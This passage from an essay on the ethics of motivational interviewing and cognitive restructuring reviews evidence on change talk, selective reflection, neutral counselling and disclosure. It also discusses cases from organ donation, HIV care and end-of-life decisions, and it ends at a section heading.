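Other researchers have used *sequential analysis* of recorded sessions to estimate how likely one kind of client remark is to come straight after one kind of counsellor remark. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* reports such an analysis of 109 sessions with heart patients. When the counsellor reflected something in favour of quitting, the patient's next remark was change talk 76 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent after a question about quitting. When the counsellor's question or reflection pointed toward carrying on smoking, the next remark was sustain talk 58 percent of the time.

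*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* reports the same pattern in 66 sessions with schizophrenia patients about taking their medication. Questions about not taking it led to sustain talk 58 percent of the time and change talk only 8 percent. When the counsellor asked about both sides at once, patients still gave more change talk than sustain talk (36 percent against 19). Perhaps these patients already leaned toward taking the medication, or could guess which answer a clinic would prefer.

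More surprisingly, the parts of MI that express respect did little to prompt change talk in the client's next reply. In the medication sessions, affirming patients or reminding them that the choice was theirs led to a neutral reply about nine times out of ten. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (2026), on clients who also had a substance use disorder, reports a similar result. Change talk followed general MI-consistent remarks like these 44 times, when chance alone would have produced 43. Questions and reflections aimed at change did lead to change talk, and those aimed at staying the same led to talk of staying the same. So in these sessions the steering, not the respect, influenced what the client said next. Respect may still have mattered, because a client who feels judged may say little, but an analysis of only the next remark would miss that.

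The findings vary. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a 2014 review, describes an analysis of 97 short sessions in an emergency department. In those sessions, MI-consistent behaviour was the only kind of counsellor behaviour that made change talk more likely. The findings may differ only because the studies group counsellors' remarks differently.

It is less clear that change talk alters what people do afterwards. The same review describes 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who drank or used drugs. The adolescents rarely said they didn't want to change or couldn't, about once every eight minutes, but these remarks strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. Giving reasons for change was associated with a larger reduction in drug use after one month. Statements of commitment predicted nothing, although an influential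 earlier study by the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein found that commitment was the only kind of change talk that predicted abstinence. A 2018 meta-analysis by Molly Magill and colleagues found that the balance between change talk and sustain talk weakly predicts later behaviour.

Change talk could also predict change without causing it. People who are about to quit smoking probably talk in favour of quitting, whoever is asking the questions. Their change talk could be a sign of motivation they already had, in which case a counsellor who elicits more of it does not make them more motivated.

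MI's own proponents give a reason to doubt that what clients say is only a sign of what they already want. Black and Helgason quote a 2015 paper in which Miller and the psychologist Gary Rose say that exploring the pros and cons equally with ambivalent clients would be expected to impede change. If clients were only reporting what they already wanted, an even-handed conversation should let them do so just as well. Miller and Rose evidently expect the selection to have its own effect.

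So there is good evidence that counsellors can shift what clients say, and suggestive evidence that this shifts what some of them do. It doesn't establish that *any* remark can have this effect. Counting change talk can't show whether a client was moved by a deeply held value or by a polite aside about her sister, and the argument depends on some asides moving clients.

### How talking could change a mind

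In his 1983 paper, Miller linked MI to several theories from social psychology, which have different implications for whether MI bypasses the client's judgement.

According to self-perception theory, people infer their opinions from what they say, much as an onlooker would. Suppose Joan notices after forty minutes that she has talked about little except cutting down, and concludes that she must want to cut down more than she thought. She has inferred this from evidence, so nothing has bypassed her judgement in the strict sense. But the counsellor helped to produce the evidence. If Joan knew that most of the questions had been about cutting down, she would treat her answers as a weaker sign of what she wants, just as Nina would have discounted Dev's praise of the flat. This influence subverts reason in the looser sense, and it is trickery if the counsellor realises what Joan is likely to infer.

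MI's gentle manner could make Joan's mistake more likely. A client whose counsellor badgers her into agreeing can tell herself she only agreed to get out of the room. Joan felt no such pressure, so she has only her own wishes to explain what she said.

Cognitive dissonance can work in two ways. Joan wants to be a patient mother, but on Tuesday she snapped at her daughter after drinking a bottle of wine. If the counsellor brings these facts together and the contrast pains her, she is responding to a real conflict between what she does and what she cares about. She can then think about what to do, with her judgement fully engaged. Miller describes MI this way in the 1994 paper.

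But discomfort can also push people to change their opinions to fit something they have just said. If Joan agrees a little too readily that wine is ruining her evenings, and then comes to believe it because taking it back would feel inconsistent, her belief hasn't come from thinking about her evenings. This would bypass her judgement, or come very close to it, since the discomfort would have had the same effect if the remark had been false.

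Miller also mentioned reactance, the tendency to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. A counsellor who avoids provoking it removes an obstacle to good judgement, because a person who defends her drinking only to win an argument isn't weighing reasons either. A simpler possibility is that answering the counsellor's questions reminds Joan of things that matter, such as waking at three in the morning, and she takes them into account. That is ordinary thinking, although the questions determine which memories come up.

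All of these processes could occur in a single session. Researchers can't distinguish them with sequential analysis, because Joan would produce the same change talk whether she was remembering, inferring or talking herself into something. They would have to ask clients what they care about, both well before the session and some time after it.

### Quantity and quality of change talk

Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, made change talk central to their account of why MI works. This worried Deci and Ryan, the psychologists who founded self-determination theory. In *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* (2012), they read Miller and Rose as saying that more change talk is better, and thought that autonomy had become less prominent.

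They object that the same amount of change talk can come from different motives. One smoker says that he wants to quit because he'd like to see his children grow up. Another says that he ought to quit because his wife keeps telling him to. A rater would count each remark once as change talk. Deci and Ryan expect only the first man's kind of talk to go with lasting change, because he has accepted the reason as his own. In *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing*, Vansteenkiste, Williams and Resnicow (2012) add that even strong statements such as "I need to stop" may come from guilt, so scoring how strongly a client speaks doesn't solve the problem.

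Deci and Ryan warn that counsellors who press for more change talk will make the conversation more controlling and its results worse. They predict this from their theory and cite no trial that tested it directly. Their warning suggests a way to tell when selective reflection is going wrong. A counsellor who hears "I suppose I should" can treat it as a success and reflect it back, or ask who thinks so. Asking may produce less change talk in the next five minutes, but it gives the client a chance to notice that the reason isn't hers.

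The warning also shows that the pressure and bypassing accounts of manipulation can both apply to the same conversation. A client who offers change talk to satisfy the counsellor is responding to mild social pressure not to refuse. If she later takes what she said as evidence of what she wants, she has also been misled.

### Three replies

In their textbook, Miller and Rollnick defend MI in general by arguing that "there is no basis for MI to work" unless the change fits the client's goals or values in some way. Black and Helgason explain that this defence is appealing because, if it is true, MI won't change the mind of a dying patient who deep down doesn't want to tell his family, so the counsellor can encourage disclosure without worrying that it might be wrong for him.

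Black and Forsberg find the claim implausible because they think reinforcing any remark may have an effect. Even if it is true, it doesn't protect clients very well. Ruth's values are consistent with both going to the class and staying at home, so MI would have something to build on in either direction. The patient who is estranged from his son may well value honesty, and a counsellor could use that although the patient has good reasons to keep his illness to himself. Nearly everyone has some value that supports nearly any ordinary change. The critics object to enlarging one motive at the expense of the client's other motives, which a counsellor can do even if, as Miller and Rollnick also say, MI "cannot manufacture" motivation in someone who has none.

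Defenders can also point out that MI often fails, even when skilled counsellors deliver it. If it could override people's judgement, one might expect it to work on nearly everybody. Black and Helgason agree that the failures lend some support to the view that MI works on real motives, but reply that even if some clients escaped manipulation, it doesn't follow that all of them did. Ruth's case shows why this reply is right. Her counsellor's summary would fail with anyone who clearly preferred to stay at home and succeed with someone evenly divided, but it would be equally one-sided in both conversations.

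The trial that Black and Helgason cite for these failures tested MI with drug users in 2003. Miller and two colleagues ran it and found almost no effect. Miller and Rollnick later blamed the manual, which told counsellors to finish the single session with a plan for change whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients grew more committed during the session, and as a group they stayed almost entirely off drugs for the following year. The others also grew more committed at first, but their commitment fell back to zero when the counsellor began on the plan. They went on using drugs often, though half as often as before.

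This makes the trial weak evidence that MI fails only when people lack the right motives. The clients who backed away had been talking themselves toward change until the counsellors pressed them, much as Deci and Ryan would predict. The trial is better evidence, in MI's favour, that these clients' judgement was still working after most of a session of selective reflection, because they noticed when the conversation moved faster than they were ready for and resisted.

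The most natural reply is that the reasons belong to the client. In *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, a questioner asked how counsellors can balance autonomy with eliciting change talk. Miller said he saw no conflict, because change talk consists of people's own motivations and ideas. When another questioner asked whether counsellors were often just disguising advice, Miller repeated that clients can and do make their own choices. Rollnick was less comfortable. He answered, "That tension is for real", and said he would ask permission to give advice openly and then stress that the choice was the client's.

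A selection of reasons can be unfair even if each reason is the client's own. Everything Dev told Nina about the flat was true, and she still got a misleading picture of it. But Nina didn't know about the goods trains, whereas Ruth knows more than the counsellor does about her knee, the fee and her evenings with Alan. Selective reflection can't deceive her about these facts. It can only affect how much weight she gives them while deciding, which is a fault of attention on Noggle's account.

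So it matters how long the fault lasts and what she does in the meantime. If Ruth signs up for the class, her knee will hurt on Wednesday and she'll miss Alan on Thursday. She can then stop going, having lost a few evenings and some money. Drinking less and giving up smoking are similar, because people face the decision again every day, usually while aware of the reasons against change. But a patient who tells his family that he is dying can't take it back, and neither can a family that has agreed to donate a relative's organs. The distorted-deliberation argument is strongest in these cases, which Black and his co-authors began with, because one lopsided conversation may settle the matter permanently.

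### When selection corrects an imbalance

The example of Ruth assumed that she was already giving her six reasons their proper weight when she arrived. Many clients don't. Suppose that Ruth last exercised in March, and has been thinking ever since about how her knee felt the next morning. She rarely thinks about her blood pressure, because she can't feel it, and her grandchildren live two hours away. In the week before the session, she thought about reasons against the class three times as often as reasons for it. A summary with three reasons for the class and one against goes some way toward giving both sides equal attention. An even summary would leave most of the imbalance in place.

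Joan's situation is similar at seven in the evening. The wine will relax her within minutes, while the bad night and the argument with her daughter are hours away and may not happen. A counsellor who gets her to talk about them on a Wednesday morning may be helping her give them the weight she herself thinks they deserve. On any of the accounts of manipulation, this looks more like reminding her than tricking her, provided the counsellor is right that she gives them too little weight in the evening.

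Miller and Rollnick don't rely on this defence when they explain why MI counsellors shouldn't give both sides equal time. They describe the ambivalent person as immobilised by pros and cons that cancel each other out, which is Ruth's case as it first stood, with three good reasons on each side. They want to get the person unstuck. This argument has some force, because a drinker who can't decide whether to stop carries on drinking. If that is dangerous, it may be better for a counsellor to tip the balance. But nothing very bad happens to Ruth if she stays undecided about an exercise class, and she may reasonably want to make the decision herself.

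Counsellors can use MI without favouring either outcome, as in work with living organ donors. People who still have doubts before donating tend to do worse after surgery, both physically and psychologically, so there is a good reason to help them resolve those doubts. In *Research on MI in Equipoise*, Zuckoff and Dew (2012) adapted MI to do this without steering people toward either choice. They held that the counsellor must welcome a decision not to donate as much as a firmer resolve to go ahead.

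A one-sided summary sounds the same whether it restores a balance or upsets one. Black and Forsberg point out that it may be hard to tell whether MI has manipulated a particular client without knowing a good deal about their values beforehand. A counsellor who sums up half an hour after first meeting Ruth doesn't have that knowledge, and her doctor's referral doesn't supply it.

The counsellor can check, though most ways of checking take time. The counsellor could ask Ruth for all her reasons and how much each one matters before reinforcing any of them, or end the summary by asking what it left out. A stricter check is to write down all six reasons and give her the page to take home. If she reads it on Sunday with Alan in the next room and still wants to go on Tuesday, the summary probably helped her see something. If the case for going looks weaker than it did in the counsellor's office,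 some of its strength came from what the counsellor left out.

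## Who chooses the direction, and has the client agreed to it?

A client can be happy with how a counsellor talks to her and still object to the goal of the conversation. Jacqueline Withers distinguished the goals of therapy from the means of reaching them in *A Special Ethical Dilemma?* (1995), her response to Miller's paper on the ethics of MI. She also asked whether MI raises any ethical problem that other psychological treatments don't.

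MI probably raises the question of whether the client has agreed to the goal more often than cognitive reframing does. Someone who sees a therapist about panic attacks wants fewer panic attacks, so the two of them agree on the goal before they start. Withers notes that therapists typically use MI when they see a need for change in someone who is ambivalent about it. Joan's doctor and counsellor both wanted her to drink less, but Joan only half wanted it. The counsellor is trying to get her to agree to that goal, and so can't also treat her agreement as permission to begin.

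MI has a stage for settling this, the focusing task, in which the counsellor and client agree on what they will work toward. But Joan might agree to talk about her drinking without agreeing that the talk should leave her wanting to drink less. If the counsellor assumes she has agreed to both, Joan has chosen the subject of the conversation but not its direction.

### Why MI's values don't settle its targets

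Miller and Rollnick say it would be unethical to use MI to sell products, to get people's consent to take part in research, or to fill beds in private treatment centres. Black and Forsberg argue that these limits don't follow from the spirit of MI, and that neither respect for autonomy nor compassion determines which changes a counsellor should encourage. If the limits did follow from that spirit, a counsellor with the right attitude could be trusted to pick the right targets.

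Respect for autonomy seems too permissive a test if it allows MI whenever the client wants the outcome. A bookmaker could then use MI to draw out a risk-loving customer's reasons for placing bets that might win him a fortune but will probably lose him a good deal of money. Most people would be uneasy about this, even though the customer wants to bet. Black and Forsberg also think the test rules out too much, because they would allow a counsellor to encourage someone with HIV to warn a sexual partner even if the client would prefer not to.

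Miller and Rollnick say that compassion excludes using MI in pursuit of self-interest, which rules out the bookmaker. But a fully compassionate oncologist could still steer a patient toward another round of chemotherapy, sincerely but wrongly believing it would be best for her, when a good deal counts against the treatment, perhaps including her own view of her life.

Black and Forsberg then change the case. The oncologist is now right that the treatment would be best for the patient, but the patient has autonomously decided to refuse it. Compassion favours trying to change her mind, and respect for autonomy favours leaving her alone. The spirit of MI includes both values and doesn't rank them.

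A defender of MI could reply that this oncologist has skipped the focusing task, because a patient who has refused chemotherapy hasn't agreed to work toward it. That seems right if her mind is made up. If she is wavering, she might agree to discuss the treatment, and the oncologist would again have to decide whether to favour one side. The reply doesn't apply to the bookmaker, because his customer would happily agree to the goal.

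So the judgement about targets has to come partly from outside MI. Black and Forsberg would consider how much the client or other people stand to benefit, how likely the method is to respect the client's autonomy in that setting, and what social and institutional conditions might change either. They don't want individual counsellors or institutions to decide this alone. That is sensible when, for example, an oncologist prefers a particular treatment, but it leaves open who else would decide in routine clinical practice.

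### Sales, beds and research

In all three of the forbidden uses, the speaker or their employer gains when the client says yes, whether or not the client benefits. That is more of a problem than the fact that somebody else gains, because other people also gain when a drunk driver stops drinking. A particular drinker may need a bed in a private clinic, but a clinic that sends counsellors to fill its beds would have them talk the same way to a drinker who would do just as well at home. Klenk considers this indifference to a person's reasons the mark of manipulation. The same worry applies to an operator that instructs a language model to sell in the style of MI.

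Vets face a milder version of this conflict. In *From Persuasion to Partnership* (2026), a review of MI in veterinary practice, Gates, Phythian and Britt note that some vets are paid according to the revenue they bring in and some corporate practices set revenue targets. They imagine a dog with a chronic skin allergy. The vet thinks a newer drug is the safest and most effective option, but the owner can't afford it and wants to hear about cheaper ones. Without quite meaning to, the vet might encourage the owner whenever she says something in favour of the newer drug and pass over her other remarks. The consultation would seem collaborative, but the owner would leave with a drug she can't afford.

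Gates and colleagues add that an owner who refuses a treatment because of its cost isn't ambivalent in the sense that MI requires. She has made a practical decision based on what she can afford. Prompting her to talk about her love for the dog would only make her feel that this sensible decision was unloving. The trickery account of manipulation fits this case best, because the owner would end up feeling guilt that her situation doesn't warrant.

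Some people still recommend using MI to recruit research participants, despite the ban on it. *Ambivalence*, a review of why patients do or don't join clinical trials, proposes taking patients through the four tasks of MI and using their change talk to reduce their resistance. The review starts from a reasonable concern about patients' distrust, but a trial exists to produce knowledge, and a participant may get nothing from it, while recruiters need participants. Miller (2013), in *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?*, lists joining a trial among the decisions on which a counsellor should stay neutral, along with adopting children and donating a kidney.

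### When to stay neutral

*Neutral counselling* means helping a client decide while taking care not to favour either option. Miller and others also call this *equipoise*, a term from health care. A counsellor can take this stance while privately holding a view about what the client should do.

Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, considers whether a counsellor should steer the client in a range of cases. When someone is deciding whether to have children, he thinks it clearly isn't the counsellor's business to tip the balance. He is "a little more swayed" when a teenager is deciding whether to use condoms. He would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, and a drunk driver, who endangers other people too. At the far end of the range, staying neutral would be hard to defend with a soldier who plays Russian roulette in his spare time or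 a sex offender thinking about new victims.

For the cases in between, he borrows a test from the psychologist Terri Moyers. It involves imagining a waitress who spends ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes pay part of the counsellor's salary, and asking whether she would be content to learn that the counsellor had no opinion. The test is good at showing when neutrality would be negligent, but less good at protecting clients. The waitress also pays for hospitals, so she might want Ruth to go to that exercise class. The test covers only what the waitress would like to see for her money, not what Ruth is entitled to decide for herself.

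A counsellor who decides to be neutral can still easily favour one side by accident. Miller recommends a *decisional balance*, in which the counsellor gives equal attention to the pros and cons of each option. This applies to everything an MI counsellor would normally use to steer, including questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. Ruth's counsellor would have to mention her husband and the cost of the class as well as her knee, and ask her to say as much about each as about her grandchildren.

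*Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance* (Miller and Rose, 2013), which Black and Helgason quote against even-handedness, traces the idea to a letter Benjamin Franklin wrote to Joseph Priestley in 1772. Franklin thought hard decisions were difficult mainly because people never have all the reasons on both sides in mind at once. He would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, add reasons for three or four days, and then strike out reasons that balanced each other until he saw which side had something left. Ruth's six equal reasons would all be struck out, leaving neither side ahead. In 1977 the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann turned this into a counselling procedure with a grid of sixteen boxes, covering gains and losses to oneself and to others. They wanted people to regret their decisions less, and didn't mind which way people decided.

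Staying neutral is probably harder than steering. Miller and Rollnick once wrote that it may take more skill, because the counsellor has to avoid influencing the client's choice by accident. Black and Helgason compare neutrality to walking a tightrope, and steering to crossing a shallow stream on stepping stones, where a misstep only gets your feet wet.

Counsellors are also poor judges of their own technique. Miller describes training 22 probation officers in MI at a two-day workshop in the late 1990s. The officers said afterwards that they had improved a great deal, but recordings made a few months later showed very modest changes, and their clients produced no more change talk than before. Gates and colleagues report a later study of 134 MI practitioners, whose ratings of their own skill had little relation to independent coders' ratings, even after a year of monthly feedback. These studies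 measured skill at MI, not neutrality, but a counsellor who sincerely reports having been even-handed may also be mistaken, and only a recording would show it.

### What listing the pros and cons does

Miller and Rose reviewed the studies they could find, up to 2012, on how a decisional balance affects behaviour. They concluded that it tends to make undecided people *less* committed to changing.

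The most direct evidence comes from a trial with 509 heavy-drinking students. MI reduced their drinking, but MI with a decisional balance added did no better than the comparison groups. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* reports this difference at the one-month follow-up. The researchers observed that the decisional balance had reminded students of what they enjoyed about drinking. In another trial, 131 students did a decisional balance in person, did one in writing or only filled in assessments, and the three groups drank about the same afterwards.

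Nenkov and Gollwitzer ran four experiments on people's own goals. Considering the good and bad consequences of pursuing a goal weakened the commitment of people who were still deciding and strengthened it in people who had already decided. Nenkov and Gollwitzer thought the people who had decided were defending their choice by giving too much weight to the reasons for it. Similarly, members of a fitness centre who went through the pros and cons of attending kept up their attendance better than members who didn't.

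In one apparent exception, college men who did a decisional balance about alcohol went on to drink less. But after the men listed both sides, the interviewer returned to each man's most important reasons for drinking less and asked him to say more about them. Miller and Rose reasonably count this as MI with an extra step.

A few other results fit the pattern. *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a meta-analysis, raises the possibility that sessions which spent longer exploring ambivalence strengthened people's reluctance. Miller and Rose also cite a study of people recovering from alcohol problems, in which those who hadn't weighed up the pros and cons of drinking were twice as likely to stay in remission over the following years. This is weak evidence, because people still weighing up whether to drink are presumably in more danger of drinking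 anyway. Miller and Rose's review rests on a fairly small number of studies, several of them with American students, and Miller invented MI. The trial with 509 students and the four experiments are harder to dismiss.

Miller and Rose conclude that counsellors should use a decisional balance with undecided people if they want to stay neutral, but not if they want their clients to change. A critic of MI would argue that if people who consider all their reasons become less committed to change than people who consider mainly the reasons for it, then part of MI's effect seems to come from leaving out the reasons against. That is what one would expect if the distorted-deliberation argument is right.

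The finding doesn't quite prove the critic right, because equal time, though fair to both options, may not lead a person to weigh the reasons correctly. The people who had already decided became more one-sided after looking at both columns. And a student who spends ten minutes describing the pleasures of drinking may give them more weight than he himself thinks they deserve.

These studies also don't show whether neutral counselling is good for clients, because they measured commitment to change, and a drop in commitment is a failure only if the change was the right choice. Miller and Rose say the outcomes to measure would be whether clients are at peace with their decision and how much they regret it later. Miller finds "curiously little experimental evidence" that a decisional balance helps with either. The main argument for using it to stay neutral is therefore the ethical one that it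 restrains the counsellor, whether or not it helps the client decide.

### Donation, HIV and talk about dying

Black and his co-authors have applied these ideas to several medical decisions. The table gives their conclusions from Black and Forsberg's paper on organ donation, their chapter on HIV care, and Black and Helgason's paper on dying patients. The last row gives Zuckoff and Dew's position on living donors for comparison.

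| Decision | Who else is affected | May the counsellor steer? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking medicine to prevent HIV infection | Sexual partners, the wider community | Yes, if other services are in place |
| Keeping up HIV treatment | Sexual partners, the wider community | Usually |
| Warning people one could infect with HIV | The people at risk | Yes |
| Telling family about HIV when they are not at risk | The family | Generally no |
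| Telling family that one is dying | The family | Preferably not, but it may be permissible |
| Donating a dead relative's organs | The recipients | Yes, where the public widely supports donation |
| Donating one's own organ | The recipient | No |

Steering is easiest to justify when silence would expose somebody else to harm. Black and Forsberg can't see how knowingly exposing a partner to HIV could be morally justified, even if telling the partner would leave the client worse off. They think going through the pros and cons evenly would wrongly suggest that keeping quiet was a legitimate option. If nobody is at risk of infection, they reach the opposite conclusion. People who fear telling their families are often right to be afraid, and in some communities they risk violence or death. A counsellor who assumes that openness is healthy could do serious harm.

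Preventive medicine clearly benefits most people who take it, but when many people in a community take it, others may stop using condoms because they believe they are now protected indirectly. Black and Forsberg therefore make their approval depend on conditions outside the consulting room, such as public education and accessible sexual health services. A counsellor could be justified in having a conversation in a city that meets those conditions, but not in having the same conversation in a city that doesn't.

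In HIV treatment, the right target can depend on the client. Taking the drugs irregularly can breed resistant strains of the virus. Black and Forsberg suggest that if a client can't or won't take them regularly, the conversation might turn to whether to take them at all. If the client firmly opposes regular treatment, it may even be permissible to steer him toward stopping for a while. A counsellor or program with the fixed target of improving adherence would keep pushing for it, even though it might by then be the wrong goal.

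Some palliative care specialists argue that counsellors must never steer dying patients, because nobody can say objectively what a good death is for another person. Black and Helgason think this goes too far. A patient who wants doctors to prolong her life no matter what may be choosing a terrible death, and it may be permissible to steer her away from it. But many choices depend on what the patient prefers, such as whether to be comfortable and sedated or lucid and in more pain. Black and Helgason think telling the family is more like these choices. The family may benefit from knowing, but medical ethics normally puts the patient first.

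Black and Helgason prefer neutral counselling here, other things being equal, but they allow steering because staff may not be skilled enough to stay neutral. A hospital that promised neutral counselling and then steered patients would be violating their autonomy in a new way, so it might be better to steer openly. This is a fair argument against making false promises, but a weaker one for steering. Staff who can't manage a neutral conversation could also just ask the patient whether he would like help telling his family, without pressing him further.

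Family consent to organ donation is the hardest case to reconcile with the others. Black and Forsberg concede that they can't guarantee MI would never manipulate a grieving family, but conclude that using it to increase consent would be permissible, and propose trials in countries where most people support donation. Wide support does make it more likely that a given family would lean toward donating anyway. Yet counsellors stay strictly neutral with living donors and with people considering a clinical trial, although in all three cases they are asking someone to do something mainly for other people.

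Unlike living donors, the relatives don't face surgery, but they make the decision while grieving and have to live with it afterwards. *The Ethics of Persuasion*, a chapter on how far staff may go in persuading families to donate, considers when the way staff ask could harm a family's later psychological well-being. If that risk is real, some of the reasons for staying neutral with living donors also apply to relatives.

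A project in nine intensive care units in New South Wales tried something closer to neutrality. Its protocol, *COMmunication with Families regarding ORgan and Tissue donation after death*, describes a specially trained staff member who raises donation separately from the news that death is inevitable, and who takes a "balanced" approach. The researchers planned to compare families' consent rates before and after the change. Consent rates are a natural measure for a donation service, but they can't show whether the conversations were balanced, and staff who know that others are counting consents may find it harder to accept a refusal.

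### Telling the client

Being open about steering could mean telling the client the aim, the technique or both. Suppose Joan's counsellor says at the start that the clinic hopes she will drink less. Joan can guess which answers will please the counsellor, but she doesn't know that the counsellor is choosing which of her remarks to repeat. If the counsellor says only "I'll come back to some of the things you say more than others," she knows that the counsellor is being selective, but not which remarks the counsellor favours. She needs to know both the aim and the technique to correct for the steering.

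Black and Helgason say that staff who steer dying patients toward telling their families must be upfront about their aims and methods, and must get the patient's consent. In a later chapter making the same argument about HIV, Black and Forsberg mention only being open about favouring disclosure. The earlier requirement is better, because a patient who knows only that the chaplain would like him to talk to his son may still mistake a lopsided summary of his own remarks for a fair one.

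The explanation need only take about fifteen seconds. Joan's counsellor could say, "I hope you'll decide to drink less. I'll ask more about your reasons for cutting down than your reasons for carrying on, and I'll repeat your reasons for cutting down more often. If I leave out something that matters to you, please say so." This gives Joan a reason to interrupt. She can also ask for a neutral conversation instead, which is more useful to her than the chance to leave.

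Gates and colleagues name informed consent as a theme, but they ask for less than this. They say vets should be clear, at least to themselves, about where they are guiding a conversation. When the vet's preference differs from the client's, the vet should follow the client's lead if the animal's welfare allows it, or else be open about the difference. This relies on vets noticing when they are steering away from what the client wants, and the same review reports that practitioners judge their own conversations badly. Telling every client at the start would work even if the vet hasn't noticed a difference.

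Consent doesn't always excuse the influence. Black and Helgason say they aren't certain that it would make manipulation permissible, and they have good reason for doubt. A smoker who has decided to quit can ask a counsellor to pressure her, much as she might ask a friend to hide her cigarettes, because she wants help with a goal she has already chosen. An ambivalent client hasn't chosen the goal yet, so in agreeing to MI she agrees to a process that may change which goal she has. If that process distorts her judgement, her earlier consent doesn't make the resulting choice any more her own, though it does mean that nobody has deceived her about what was going on.

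Some clients also can't easily refuse. If a probation officer tells a man that they will be encouraging him to stop using drugs, he may say "fine" because the officer writes reports to the court. Miller and Rose say that probation officers "seldom fret" about whether to be neutral. The officers may be right not to, since the court has already set the direction. But then the officer should present it as the court's aim, not as one the two of them chose together. Otherwise, on the pressure account, the officer would be making refusal worse for the man and hiding this behind a friendly manner.

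The grieving family is the most uncomfortable case. It would seem cruel for staff to tell a mother whose son has just died, "I'll be repeating your reasons for donating more than your reasons against." That may be only because technical explanations don't belong at a deathbed. But it may also be because the family would object if they knew about the technique, and if so, keeping quiet about it doesn't make it kinder. Hospital staff could avoid the problem by saying openly that they hope the family will donate and why, and stopping there.

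### Would MI survive being explained?

A counsellor might worry that explaining the method openly would stop it from working. Miller gives some grounds for the worry, since he thinks that clients' own arguments persuade them only if they don't feel pushed into making them. Joan might feel pushed once she knows that the questions have a direction.

How the explanation affects Joan depends on how MI works. If MI helps by reminding her that she wakes at three in the morning, the explanation should barely weaken the effect, because she will still be waking then. If it works through self-perception or the discomfort of being inconsistent, the effect should shrink, because she can now attribute some of what she said to the counsellor's questions. She might also resist more when she hears what the counsellor wants, or resist less because the counsellor has been honest and asked her to object.

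Disclosure can therefore serve as a rough test of how MI works. If MI works equally well on clients who understand it, it probably doesn't depend on their ignorance. But Joan may nod at the explanation and forget it ten minutes later, so an effect that survives disclosure doesn't prove that she corrected for anything. An explanation can also spoil things that aren't manipulative. For example, a compliment sounds worse if the speaker first announces that affirming people tends to strengthen their confidence.

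People have asked the same question about nudges, but MI has to be compared with the right kind of nudge. For example, a form might enrol new employees in a pension unless they tick a box. The employer could print an explanation at the top, saying that most people leave such boxes alone and that the form is written this way for that reason. Many employees would still leave the box alone, because ticking it takes some effort and thought, and the explanation removes neither. If a default of this kind keeps its effect after disclosure, that supports using defaults openly, but we can infer little from it about MI. The suspected trick in MI is a mistaken belief about where one's own words came from, which an explanation would correct directly.

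Nudges that work by suggestion are a closer match. If a canteen puts the salad first and customers take this as a hint about what most people eat, telling them the manager just wants to sell more salad would remove the hint. The match still isn't exact, because the customer makes one small choice and has no relationship with the manager, whereas Joan may talk to her counsellor for an hour, several times, about something that frightens her. She may trust an honest counsellor more, and that trust could make up for some of the effect lost through the explanation. It could also make her less inclined to correct for the selection she has just heard about.

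An experiment on counselling itself would be more informative than any of these comparisons. Researchers could give half of a group of drinkers the fifteen-second explanation before an MI session, and give the other half an equally long statement about confidentiality. They would then compare the two groups' change talk and how much they drank six months later. They could also show each participant all the reasons that person had given for and against changing, and ask whether the counsellor's summary had been fair.

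## Does cognitive restructuring aim at truth or at comfort?

A therapist could explain cognitive restructuring to Joan and it would still work, since she fills in the worksheet herself. Her belief that she can't relax without a drink fell from 90 to 50 based on her own evidence. If manipulation means changing someone's mind without engaging their reason, this seems about as far from it as therapy can get. *Cognitive Aspects of CBT* (2015), a textbook chapter from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, describes the goal as thinking more accurately, not necessarily more positively.

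The objection to restructuring is that the therapist knows which way Joan's rating should move before she starts writing. No therapist hands out a thought record hoping that a client will go from 90 to 95. *Three ways to change your mind* (Moorey, 2023) mentions that therapists sometimes call the exercise "taking the thought to court". The comparison fails if the same side always wins. If the therapist prefers the new thought because it hurts less, Joan has taken part in an inquiry with only one acceptable result.

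### Changing minds or guiding discovery

Christine Padesky, an American psychologist who co-wrote the CBT workbook *Mind Over Mood*, raised a version of this worry with her colleagues in her 1993 London address, *Socratic Questioning*. She opened with a series of questions, including whether it is a mistake to ask questions without a goal in mind. In *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (2019), she recalls that many cognitive therapists were then teaching Socratic questioning as a way to change clients' minds. She thought its purpose should be to guide discovery.

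Her example was Stuart, a depressed client who called himself a complete failure in every way. One therapist already had an answer ready and reminded him of his successes to talk him out of this belief. Another asked what he would like to be different, which the therapist couldn't have known in advance. Stuart worked out that he wanted to talk to his children more, laugh more and encourage them.

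Padesky's approach now has a scoring manual, the *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale Manual* (2023), according to which good therapists follow the data instead of aiming for a predetermined endpoint, and are as curious about facts that don't fit their model as about facts that do. With Joan, this would mean asking as carefully about her two miserable evenings without wine as about the walking holiday. In a training video, the Center for Deployment Psychology recommends the same restraint on practical grounds, because a therapist who has a clear agenda when questioning a patient can miss things that matter.

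Socrates is a poor model for therapists. *Guided therapy* points out that he usually knew exactly where his questions were going, and often used them to make people admit their ignorance. A therapist who knows the answer might do better to say it. Neenan and Dryden, in *Guided discovery*, advise therapists to stop asking questions when a client would clearly benefit from a direct explanation. This is also good ethical advice, because a client can disagree with a statement more easily than with a conclusion she seems to have reached herself.

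But a client can discover something without finding out what is true. Stuart's better therapist never established whether he was a failure. Padesky now likes to end by asking, among other things, which ideas would be most helpful to the client and how the client would like to be, and she says that Socratic dialogue is no longer limited to finding information that corrects a belief. These questions leave the endpoint open and let the client choose, which answers much of the charge of manipulation, but they don't support the claim that restructuring makes people's thinking more accurate.

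Padesky also recommends that therapists repeat clients' exact words and have clients write the summary by hand, so that the discovery feels like their own. This would strengthen clients' belief in a bad conclusion as much as in a good one. If a therapist has asked Joan mostly about the evidence on one side, writing the summary herself will make it harder for her to notice the imbalance.

### What makes a thought a good one

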